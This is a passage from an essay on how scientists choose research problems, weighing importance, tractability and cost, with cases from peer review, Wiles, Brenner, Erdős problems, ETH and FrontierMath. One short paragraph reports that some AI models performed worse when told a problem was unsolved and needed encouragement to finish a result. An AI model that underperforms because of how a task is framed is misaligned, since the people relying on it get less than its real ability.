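One failed committee, described by a member who had opposed it from the start, is weak evidence that central ranking is impossible. American astronomers have had more success with ranking. According to Bromley, the government followed their ranked lists of projects fairly closely for 40 years. He also saw a danger in the lists. Astronomers grew reluctant to reorder projects already in the queue, which left little room to respond to surprises such as the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

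The jigsaw analogy also leaves out the question of importance. Its helpers all want to finish the same picture, so every piece that fits is progress. A scientist can learn from colleagues' results which steps have become possible, and so how tractable a problem is, but may still not know whether the problem matters. Polanyi explicitly set aside the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories, where somebody has to decide what the work is for.

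### What experts say they decide

Scientists and engineers often, but not always, mention importance when describing their own work. In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, Price, Kim and colleagues (2020) interviewed 52 experts in ten fields, including medicine. They drew up a list of decisions from initial conversations, then held 31 longer interviews in which each expert talked through a problem from their work that they had eventually solved. They checked the transcripts for decisions that the experts stated or that their actions implied, and arrived at a list of 29.

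Experts discussed what was important in their field in 61% of the interviews, and the broader implications of their results in 65%. They more often discussed whether the problem suited their expertise (77%) and whether it was solvable and worth the difficulty (74%). Every interview included decisions about which features of the problem mattered and what mental model to use for predictions. One earth scientist covered goals, fit and importance together. She wanted to map and date the earliest volcanic rocks associated with Yellowstone. The project suited her group, and eruptions of that type had played a part in major extinctions.

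These percentages don't measure how much weight experts give to importance. Physicians diagnosing patients and engineers in companies often don't pick their problems, so some of them had less reason to discuss importance. Price and colleagues recorded which decisions people made, not how they made them, and heard only about problems that ended in success. They also found no fixed order for the decisions. Some experts began by asking what was important, while others began with a curious observation and worked out its significance later. This fits Yanai and Lercher's view that scientists often find their questions in the middle of other work.

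### How well reviewers foresee importance

Testing whether people can judge importance in advance requires recorded judgements, which peer review provides, and a wait of several years. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, ran an unusually careful test of its peer review in 2014, and the two programme chairs returned to the data seven years later.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports an experiment in which about a tenth of a conference's 1,678 submissions went to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other had accepted, compared with a little under a quarter expected by chance.

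Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. About half of the variation that remains after correcting for harshness comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

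Cortes and Lawrence then compared the scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at predicting which strong papers would be most influential.

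Much of this contrast, though perhaps not all, arises because accepted papers have similar scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Suppose that scores and log citations both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.29 across all submissions. If the conference accepted the top-scoring quarter, the expected correlation would be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, about two standard errors below the expected value.

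The main score covered soundness, clarity and originality as well as significance, so a careful paper on a dull question could score well. Reviewers also answered a separate question about whether the work might have a major impact or was merely incremental. Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clear papers and clear papers also attract citations.

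If citations measured value perfectly, 0.16 would be an estimate of r, the correlation between ratings and log value. With a spread of s = 1.5, a paper rated one standard deviation higher would then be worth about 1.27 times as much. But citations mostly record what other researchers found useful in their own papers. They come closest to measuring how much further research a result makes possible, and can miss a method that companies adopt or a finding that changes medical practice. If citations correlate with importance at only 0.5, and ratings are related to citations only through importance, then r would be 0.16/0.5, or 0.32. That is still below the roughly 0.46 needed for choosing a problem one standard deviation better to match working twice as fast. However, r could be higher among all submissions than among accepted papers alone.

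These reviewers also had an advantage over anyone choosing a problem, because they could read the finished paper. But a researcher who has thought about a problem for months may know much more about it than a reviewer with several papers to review.

### Weeding out and ranking

Grant reviewers judge work before anyone has done it, which is closer to problem selection. In an interview for Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, the economist Leila Agha described a common criticism that peer review can weed out weak proposals but is not very good at identifying path-breaking ones. She and Danielle Li of Harvard Business School tested peer review on more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008.

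The agency's panels rank proposals by percentile, and a lower number is better. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants, experience and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. The panels had therefore seen something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records, and they had some ability to spot exceptional work.

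In 2016 Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants in the top two percentiles earned significantly more citations than the rest, but from the third percentile to the twentieth the scores were almost useless for ranking grants. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

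The two analyses are compatible because grants vary so much in their results that a 15% difference in the average is hard to see in any single case. The median grant led to 116 citations, but a few very successful grants raised the mean to 291. A 15% improvement benefits an agency that funds thousands of projects, but a scientist using scores like these to choose between two good projects would do little better than by tossing a coin. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers only identify the best 20% of proposals and let a lottery or the agency's priorities decide among them.

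The NIH data do not show whether reviewers are good at weeding out bad proposals, because nearly all the grants had already passed that test. Weeding out bad proposals should be easier than predicting which sound ones will matter, since any competent reader can notice a missing control group or a question that someone has already answered. Whether a sound project will matter depends on how the experiments turn out and what other people later do with the results, neither of which is in the proposal. Reviewers may be unable to agree on a large share of the work they judge. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) cites an analysis that placed about 45% of NeurIPS papers in 2015, and 30% in 2016, in a "messy middle" where agreement between reviewers was close to random.

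Grant scores are flawed evidence of a problem's importance for the same reason as conference scores. NIH reviewers consider significance, approach, innovation, the investigator's skill and the research environment, but only significance is clearly about the importance of the problem. A panel could predict citations fairly well by recognising good experimenters, even if it couldn't tell which problems matter.

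### How evaluators mark novel ideas

An experiment at an American medical school came closer to testing judgements of ideas alone. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, helped run a real grant competition on endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it. Applicants submitted research ideas instead of detailed project plans, so questions such as budgeting did not affect the scores, according to Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’*.

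Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that evaluators misunderstand ideas from outside the established way of thinking. But they could not assign novelty at random, and could not rule out that highly novel ideas really are worse on average. A lower score might therefore be correct, but it could still mislead a researcher who hopes for one great success, because the kind of idea that usually fails may have the best chance of an extraordinary result.

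Evaluators also gave proposals lower scores the closer the proposals were to their own expertise. The nearest and most distant evaluators differed by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. The pattern was not consistent with self-interest, and Boudreau and colleagues suggested that specialists notice more faults. When a simulation used only the scores of the evaluators closest to each proposal, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average in the ranking of 150. A researcher who asks a specialist about one idea and an outsider about another should therefore expect the specialist to be harsher, even if the ideas are equally good.

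## Judging whether a problem can be solved now

When Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin in 1937, the most complicated molecule whose structure anyone had worked out with X-rays was a dye with 58 atoms. Haemoglobin has thousands. An X-ray photograph records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which is how its peaks and troughs line up with those of the other beams. Without the phases, nobody can calculate where the atoms lie. Perutz worked for 16 years before showing in 1953 that he could recover the phases by attaching mercury atoms to the molecule, and he had the structure six years later.

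For those 16 years he had crystals, equipment and the skill to use them, but he had no attack in Hamming's sense, because no method he could use would work out the positions of the atoms from the photographs. The choice turned out well, but someone judging it in 1945 would have had good reason to call the problem intractable.

### The parts of an attack

An attack on a problem needs a method that could plausibly solve it. One way to check is to write down every step between what people know now and the answer. Gaps like the one in Perutz's plan are easy to overlook while the earlier steps are going well. Long plans are less likely to work than they look. A plan with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has a 33% chance of working. Adding a second, independent plan of the same quality raises the chance that at least one works to about 55%.

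Researchers lose less time on a bad plan if they can check results along the way. Suppose each of the five steps takes a year, and researchers learn at the end of each year whether that step worked. They can stop at the first failure, so they should expect to spend about 3.4 years on the plan instead of five. If they could resolve all the uncertainty in the first year, the expected time would fall to 2.3 years.

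Feedback also has to be quick. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) observes that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where people can check results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. Results in biology take longer to check. Anthropic had its Claude models design small proteins that would bind to 15 target proteins. The models produced and screened candidates by computer in a day or two, but testing designs like these in a laboratory takes weeks. The models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. On one target, 40% of one model's designs worked, but none of the 90 designs worked on another, a flexible protein with a smooth surface that is hard to bind to. Two problems that look alike and seem suited to the same methods can therefore differ greatly in tractability.

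Finally, the approach has to suit the researcher's skills and equipment. If it needs ten years of training in a neighbouring field, few people who lack that training can use it. This fit between approach and researcher mattered a great deal in the best-known case of a problem that became tractable almost overnight.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles came across the problem at ten and tried to solve it as a teenager, but he put it aside when he became a research student at Cambridge in the 1970s. He later told the American television series *NOVA* that the only techniques for attacking it were about 130 years old and did not seem to get to the root of it. He could have spent years on it and got nowhere. He worked instead with his supervisor,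 John Coates, on elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b.

In the mid-1980s the German mathematician Gerhard Frey connected the two subjects. Suppose Fermat was wrong, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime number p of at least 5. Frey used these numbers to write down an elliptic curve,

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ),

which would have very odd properties. Number theorists had come to suspect that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is *modular*, meaning that it matches one of a family of highly symmetrical functions called modular forms. Frey's curve did not look as if it could match any of them. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what the argument still lacked, and Kenneth Ribet proved the missing piece in 1986. After that, anyone who proved that elliptic curves are modular would also have proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

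Wiles heard about Ribet's theorem that summer and began work at once. The theorem meant that he could attempt Fermat by trying to prove that elliptic curves are modular, though it made that no easier to prove. The modularity conjecture was a central question in number theory, and a proof for even some kinds of elliptic curve would be a significant result. If Wiles failed to prove Fermat, he would probably still have something worth publishing. He also happened to have spent a decade on elliptic curves. He told *NOVA* that it is fine to work on any problem as long as it generates interesting mathematics along the way.

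Other experts with the same information judged differently. Coates said afterwards that he had been very sceptical that anyone could yet prove the modularity conjecture. Ribet thought it was completely inaccessible and did not try to prove it.

Wiles worked on the proof for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced it in June 1993. A referee then found a gap. Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor, by combining the method that had failed with an earlier one he had abandoned. So even after seven years, Wiles had not seen that one of his steps did not work. His success also doesn't prove that Coates and Ribet were wrong to think the odds were poor, and nobody has counted the mathematicians who spent seven years on a famous conjecture and failed.

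### Brenner's worm

Sydney Brenner made a problem tractable by changing it. In June 1963 he wrote to Perutz, then head of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, that biologists had solved nearly all the classical problems of molecular biology or would within ten years. He wanted to move on to the nervous system and to development, the process by which a single cell becomes an animal. But nobody had defined the problems in these fields clearly, he wrote, so nobody knew which experiments to do.

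Molecular geneticists owed part of their success to bacteria and the viruses that infect them, which are simple and multiply in enormous numbers. Brenner looked for an animal with the same advantages and settled on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. It eats bacteria, lives in a dish and produces a new generation in three or four days. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, which makes it easy to breed mutants. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells apart from its eggs and sperm, and 302 of them are nerve cells. The worm is small enough to be cut into thin slices and photographed in full with an electron microscope.

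"How do genes build a nervous system?" was too broad a question to investigate directly, but a biologist could start experiments on a narrower one: "Which mutations make this worm move badly, and which of its cells do they affect?" Brenner's main paper on the worm's genetics came out in 1974, eleven years after the letter, and described about 100 genes. By 1983 John Sulston and colleagues had traced every cell division from the egg to the adult, and in 1986 Brenner's group published a map of the connections between the nerve cells.

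Recasting a problem is risky, because the answer to the new question may not answer the old one. For one part of development, the answer found in worms also applied to people. Both kill off certain cells as they grow, and the worm genes that control this turned out to have human counterparts. Brenner, Sulston and Robert Horvitz shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2002. The map of connections in the worm's nervous system has been immensely useful to biologists, but it did not by itself explain how 302 nerve cells produce the worm's behaviour, and it explained human behaviour even less.

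Brenner correctly judged that the worm would be practical to study, but he could check much of that within months by growing worms and looking for mutants. Forecasting how long a problem will stay unsolved is harder when nobody has an approach to test.

### Hilbert's ranking

In Paris in 1900, the German mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of problems for the coming century. He said a mathematical problem should be "difficult in order to entice us, yet not completely inaccessible". To show what a good problem can do, he cited Fermat's Last Theorem, which led Ernst Kummer to important new ideas in algebra even though Kummer could not prove it in general. Hilbert's criterion is close to Medawar's, but Hilbert also valued difficulty because hard problems force people to invent methods. His criterion is of little use to someone who cannot tell a difficult problem from an inaccessible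 one.

By one account, Hilbert could not tell which problems could be solved soon either. In a lecture in Göttingen around 1920, he is supposed to have ranked three problems by when mathematicians would solve them. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how prime numbers are spread out. The youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody present would live to see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

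The problems were solved in exactly the reverse of the predicted order. Aleksandr Gelfond found a method for closely related numbers in 1929, and Rodion Kuzmin extended it to 2 to the power √2 in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Wiles completed his proof in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, 83 years after Hilbert's death.

The story comes from Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970) and depends on the memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended the lecture as a student. Siegel had reason to remember it because he had worked out a proof for 2 to the power √2 from Gelfond's method. According to Reid, he reminded Hilbert of the lecture in a letter at the time. The letter makes the story more credible than an anecdote that first appears fifty years later, but Siegel is still the only witness.

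Even if the story is accurate, it is weak evidence that experts forecast badly. Someone who ranked three problems at random would get the order exactly backwards one time in six. The reasons Hilbert was wrong are more instructive. He was optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis because of real recent progress, but progress does not show how much work remains. He saw no method for the transcendence problem, and a new one arrived within ten years. Perutz, Wiles and Gelfond all benefited from methods that nobody could have included in a plan ten years earlier.

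### Open and neglected

A problem can also stay open because hardly anyone has tried to solve it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed so many problems, in so many papers and letters, that people lost track of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

Some Erdős problems listed as open had already been solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), used OpenAI's model GPT-5 to search the literature. They found published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems site did not list as solved, and significant partial progress on ten more. They wrote that mathematicians had wasted effort on already-solved problems because the sources were scattered. Scientific American's *Is AI on the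 precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions.

Enthusiasts who set out to solve the Erdős problems also found that some had already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces Problem 397 to a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

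In January 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine. In May another DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved 9 of 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes belonged to seven problems, only four of which the system had unambiguously resolved.

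Bloom, who knows the problems well, wrote with Adamczewski that many of those AI had solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Neglect explains why these problems were still open, but not why the other 98% of the January list was, which the model neither solved nor found already solved. It also doesn't explain three of the problems AI solved, which Adamczewski and Bloom single out as famous and the subject of many papers. One was the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

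The number of years a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty, and the number of serious attempts is a better one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods can solve a problem, and that if they can, each competent attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding. After five failed attempts, the researcher should lower the 50% estimate to about 14%, but should leave it unchanged if the problem has been open for fifty years and nobody has tried it.

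This is a reason to search the literature before choosing a problem, and then to find out who has tried to solve it and how they failed. Neglected problems may be easy, but people may also have been right to think the answers would matter little. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. A researcher who wants an important problem would do better to look among those, or among problems that people avoid for reasons other than doubts about their importance.

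### When everyone believes a problem is impossible

One such reason is a shared belief that nobody can succeed. Theoretical computer scientists rarely know how to prove that a task needs a long time to compute, so they assume that certain tasks are hard and work out what follows. One of the most influential of these assumptions was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The solver has to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c greater than zero.

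In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes what rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). One example is the problem of finding k people in a network who all know one another. The obvious method is to check every group of k people, and if ETH were true, no method could do essentially better for large k. In practice, such a theorem helps researchers choose problems, because someone hoping to find a faster method would learn that success would overturn ETH and could reasonably work on something else.

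In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every constant c > 0. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly posted simpler proofs.

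After ETH was refuted, Bill Gasarch published an unchanged draft, written two years earlier, of his reasons for believing it. It appeared in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to do better, and that it was his opinion. He wished for a stronger argument, like the one for P ≠ NP, the belief that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. If P ≠ NP were false, a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for a vast range of other problems, which seems too good to be true. He knew of no similar argument for ETH. He gave the same reasons for two other hardness assumptions, which AI systems also overturned that month, though by tiny margins. One assumption was that a problem about sums of three numbers needs about n² steps, and the new algorithm takes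 n^1.9992.

Past failure is good evidence only if people keep trying. Once a field agrees that a problem is impossible, fewer people attempt it, so each further year without a solution is weaker evidence, even though it may feel stronger.

It is hard to establish how much ETH discouraged researchers. Nobody seems to have surveyed those who gave up on faster algorithms because of it, and Fortnow does not claim that it kept people away. Specialists continued to make modest improvements to their methods for 3-SAT. The best algorithms took about 1.307ⁿ steps, and from 2005 onwards the improvements came in the fourth decimal place or beyond. This pattern would be expected if researchers thought a much faster algorithm was out of reach, but also if they had looked for one and not found it. O'Donnell and Kintali simplified the proof quickly, which suggests that the ideas were within human reach,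 although simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one.

The belief was also a better guide than its falsity suggests. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists would probably not disprove assumptions of this kind in the near future, and it took them more than ten years. People who wanted useful software lost nothing by believing in ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Avoiding the problem was therefore a good choice for anyone who wanted a faster program, though people who wanted to prove a great theorem may have missed one.

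A shared belief can also lead people to look for the wrong answer to a problem they do work on. Mathematicians generally thought that the unit distance conjecture was true, and were surprised when the OpenAI model found a counterexample. AI models seem to pick up such beliefs from what people write. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress if he said that a problem was unsolved, so he and Price learned to make it sound easier than it was. Anthropic reported something similar when Claude improved a bound on the Riemann zeta function in August 2026. Claude initially expressed doubt about its finding, possibly because of what it had learned about the difficulty of open problems, and reached the full result after some encouragement.

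Sometimes nobody considers that a question could be answered. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that computers can multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected either that somebody would soon improve on 2.25 or that a long period without progress would gradually persuade him that nobody could. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that anyone might prove 2.25 to be the best possible. OpenAI did so for a standard model of computation before the end of November. Fortnow has been similarly surprised. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself and had given up predicting what it would prove next. He made an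 exception for P versus NP, which he still believes needs techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

### Rating difficulty in advance

Most of these forecasts are known only because they failed memorably. A fairer test needs a fixed set of problems, with expert ratings recorded beforehand. The research group Epoch AI created such a set at the start of 2026, using 14 unsolved problems contributed by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the contributors put each problem into one of four classes of notability, which is close to what this account calls importance. They estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted it, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it, and their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

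The mathematicians warned that the guesses about time might be no better than noise. Epoch AI thought such a wide range must carry a little information. It also asked for problems with at least an 80% chance of having a solution of the required form, but contributors were often unsure when the chance was between 50% and 80%. By July 2026, when it had expanded the set to 50 problems, it estimated that 10% to 40% of them had no such solution.

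Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the four classes by who would care about a solution. The table gives an example of each class and what has happened to it since.

| Class | Who would care | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have worked on it, but no large research programme gives it priority | Building large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) without a certain property | Solved with GPT-5.4 Pro, then removed as not notable enough |
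| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good | Describing a group of symmetries connected with the 2-adic numbers | Solved in July 2026 by a mathematician working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro |
| Major advance | A typical number theorist or graph theorist would take note | Finding a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the group M₂₃ | Solved by August 2026 by a team that used AI |
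| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know | An algorithm to decide whether one crossing change can untie a knot | Removed because the computer check was unreliable |

People solved three of the examples, in order from least to most notable. Three cases are weak evidence, particularly since notability is not the same as difficulty. But mathematicians tend to work hardest on the problems they care about, so most of the easy notable problems have already been solved.

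The hypergraph problem shows how quickly tractability can change. Will Brian and Paul Larson posed it in a 2019 paper but failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Barreto and Price obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian told Epoch AI in *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that he had wondered about the same approach, but it had seemed hard to work out. Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. Three older models failed in all 12 attempts, while three newer ones succeeded in 5 out of 12. At the launch, Epoch AI had written that the models of the day did not show much promise on the problems.

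Another problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. It had been the smallest unsolved case since 2005. Epoch AI added it in February 2026, and in August three people working with Claude announced a solution. One of them, Levent Alpöge, described it as "weekend fun" (quoted in Nechita 2026, *New Hadamard matrices*). They had also found matrices for all the other unsolved orders up to 2,000.

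Deciding who solved such problems is not always easy. Epoch AI first credited the M₂₃ result to humans, because members of the team could not draw a sharp line between their own reasoning and the AI's. In September it introduced a separate label for problems that people solve with AI and probably could not have solved without it.

Even this careful exercise relied on what mathematicians already believed. Epoch AI left out problems that asked for a counterexample to a conjecture most mathematicians thought true, reasoning that none was likely to exist. That rule would have excluded the search for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI did include a problem that amounted to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a major topology question on which mathematicians had no consensus. An OpenAI model disproved that conjecture in papers dated 4 December 2026.

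For a second test, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He picked 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget per attempt. Four models solved none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and three more in extra attempts with larger budgets.

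All 68 problems looked hard to Bloom, but they varied widely in difficulty for GPT-6 Astra. It solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, at a cost of between $47 and $271, and Problem 126 in all four. It failed at most of the other problems every time, over 172 attempts in total. It may have got further on some of them than this suggests, because it had to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which can take far more work than finding the argument.

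Epoch AI concluded in September that AI breakthroughs on problems like these were real but still fairly uncommon. In October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts that, as Epoch AI notes, solved many of the 68. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) put the total at 372 major open problems, less than 10% of those OpenAI had tried. That implies more than 3,700 attempted problems and over 3,300 failures. In August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

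Trying each of Bloom's 68 problems would have been a better guide to choosing among them than asking an expert which looked easiest. GPT-6 Astra's first attempts at all 68 cost roughly $20,000 in total, and Lean could check any resulting proof. A biologist choosing between two animals, or a physicist choosing between two detectors, can seldom test the options so cheaply and still has to rely on judgement for much of the decision.

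## Combining importance, tractability and cost

Medawar's rule doesn't help a researcher choose between a safe, modest problem and a risky, important one. Other rules do, but those that offer more definite guidance require the researcher to know or guess more beforehand.

A hypothetical researcher has five candidate problems. Her unit of value is what she would otherwise produce in an average year, and she uses it to measure what the world would gain from solving each problem. She therefore gives up one unit for every year she spends on a problem. If she fails, she gets nothing.

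| Problem | Payoff if solved | Chance of success | Cost in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 3 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Safe | 10 | 90% | 2 |
| Ambitious | 25 | 40% | 4 |
| Long shot | 40 | 10% | 2 |
| Thankless | 8 | 30% | 2 |

### Striking out the worst

The biologist Uri Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, plotted problems on two axes, feasibility and interest. Feasibility, which he measured by the expected time to finish, depends on the laboratory's skills and equipment. Interest is the expected increase in knowledge. If one problem is better than another on both axes, the researcher erases the worse one. The remaining problems form the *Pareto front*, along which choosing a more interesting problem means accepting a less feasible one.

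The thankless problem can be ruled out immediately because it takes as many resources as the safe one, yields less and is less likely to succeed. Alon thought that much current research was like this, difficult and of little interest, partly because scientists assume that hard work must be good work.

Erasing problems this way takes no arithmetic, since the researcher only has to say which of two problems is easier and which is more interesting. But it usually leaves several problems on the list. If she rated ten problems and the two sets of ratings were unrelated, about three would remain on average. If she added a separate rating for cost, also unrelated to the others, about five would remain. In practice even more should remain, because other people have already solved most of the problems that were both important and easy.

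Alon chose among the remaining problems by career stage. A new graduate student needs an easy problem, because early success builds confidence. The next problem can be more interesting. Postdoctoral researchers have little time and need problems that are both feasible and interesting. Someone starting a laboratory has to choose a field for at least ten years, and may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects for students.

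Alon treats interest as personal. He suggested asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth, and he expected people to do better science on problems that fascinate them. Two researchers can therefore draw different Pareto fronts from the same list of problems. This is a drawback for a funder, who has to compare how work on different problems would benefit everyone else, but not for a student choosing a long-term project.

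### Value for the effort

Multiplying payoff by the chance of success gives the expected payoff. The ambitious problem has the highest, at 10 units to the safe problem's 9, but it takes four years. In that time the researcher could do both the quick and safe problems, with a combined expected payoff of 11.9 units, and have eighteen months left over.

If time is limited and the results add up, she should therefore rank problems by expected payoff per year. The quick problem scores 5.7, the safe one 4.5, the ambitious one 2.5 and the long shot 2. This ranking can mislead when each project takes up a large share of the available time. If she has exactly two years, starting with the quick problem would leave too little time for the safe one, and she would do better to start with the safe one.

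The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out a more general rule in his 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research." Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads the note as an economic model of how scientists select projects, and thinks it could arguably be called the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce saw that most investigations can go on indefinitely, so a scientist has to decide both which ones to begin and how far to take each one.

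He put the rule in plain words in a later text, *Economy of Research*. He said a researcher should begin with the study that brings the greatest return and continue until its return falls to what a second study would bring at its start. The researcher should then carry on both, at rates that keep their returns equal, until a third becomes equally worthwhile. The return here is marginal, meaning what the next month of work adds. If a month would add more on one problem than on another, moving a month from the second to the first increases the total, so time is best divided when no such move helps.

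Suppose that m months on one problem produce a benefit of 2√m, and m months on another produce √m. After m months, another month is worth about 1/√m on the first problem and half that on the second. An extra month is therefore worth the same on either problem when the first has had four times as much time. Someone with ten months gets the most benefit, 7.1, by spending eight on the first and two on the second. Spending all ten on the first yields 6.3, and dividing them equally yields 6.7.

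Peirce knew about diminishing returns from his work on measurement. Averaging four independent observations halves the error of a single one, but halving it again takes twelve more. He applied his theory to an experiment with a pendulum that could swing from either end, and calculated how long to swing it each way. In a simplified case, the time in each position should be proportional to the distance from the support to the pendulum's centre of mass.

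Peirce thought whole sciences behaved the same way. William Wollaston had made great chemical discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand chemists in Peirce's day, with elaborate apparatus, could not produce results as interesting. Peirce concluded that trained people should keep using the equipment they had, but that new money should go mainly to new fields. His reasoning assumed that the aim was truth, and he noted that the economics were entirely different for people who sought personal distinction.

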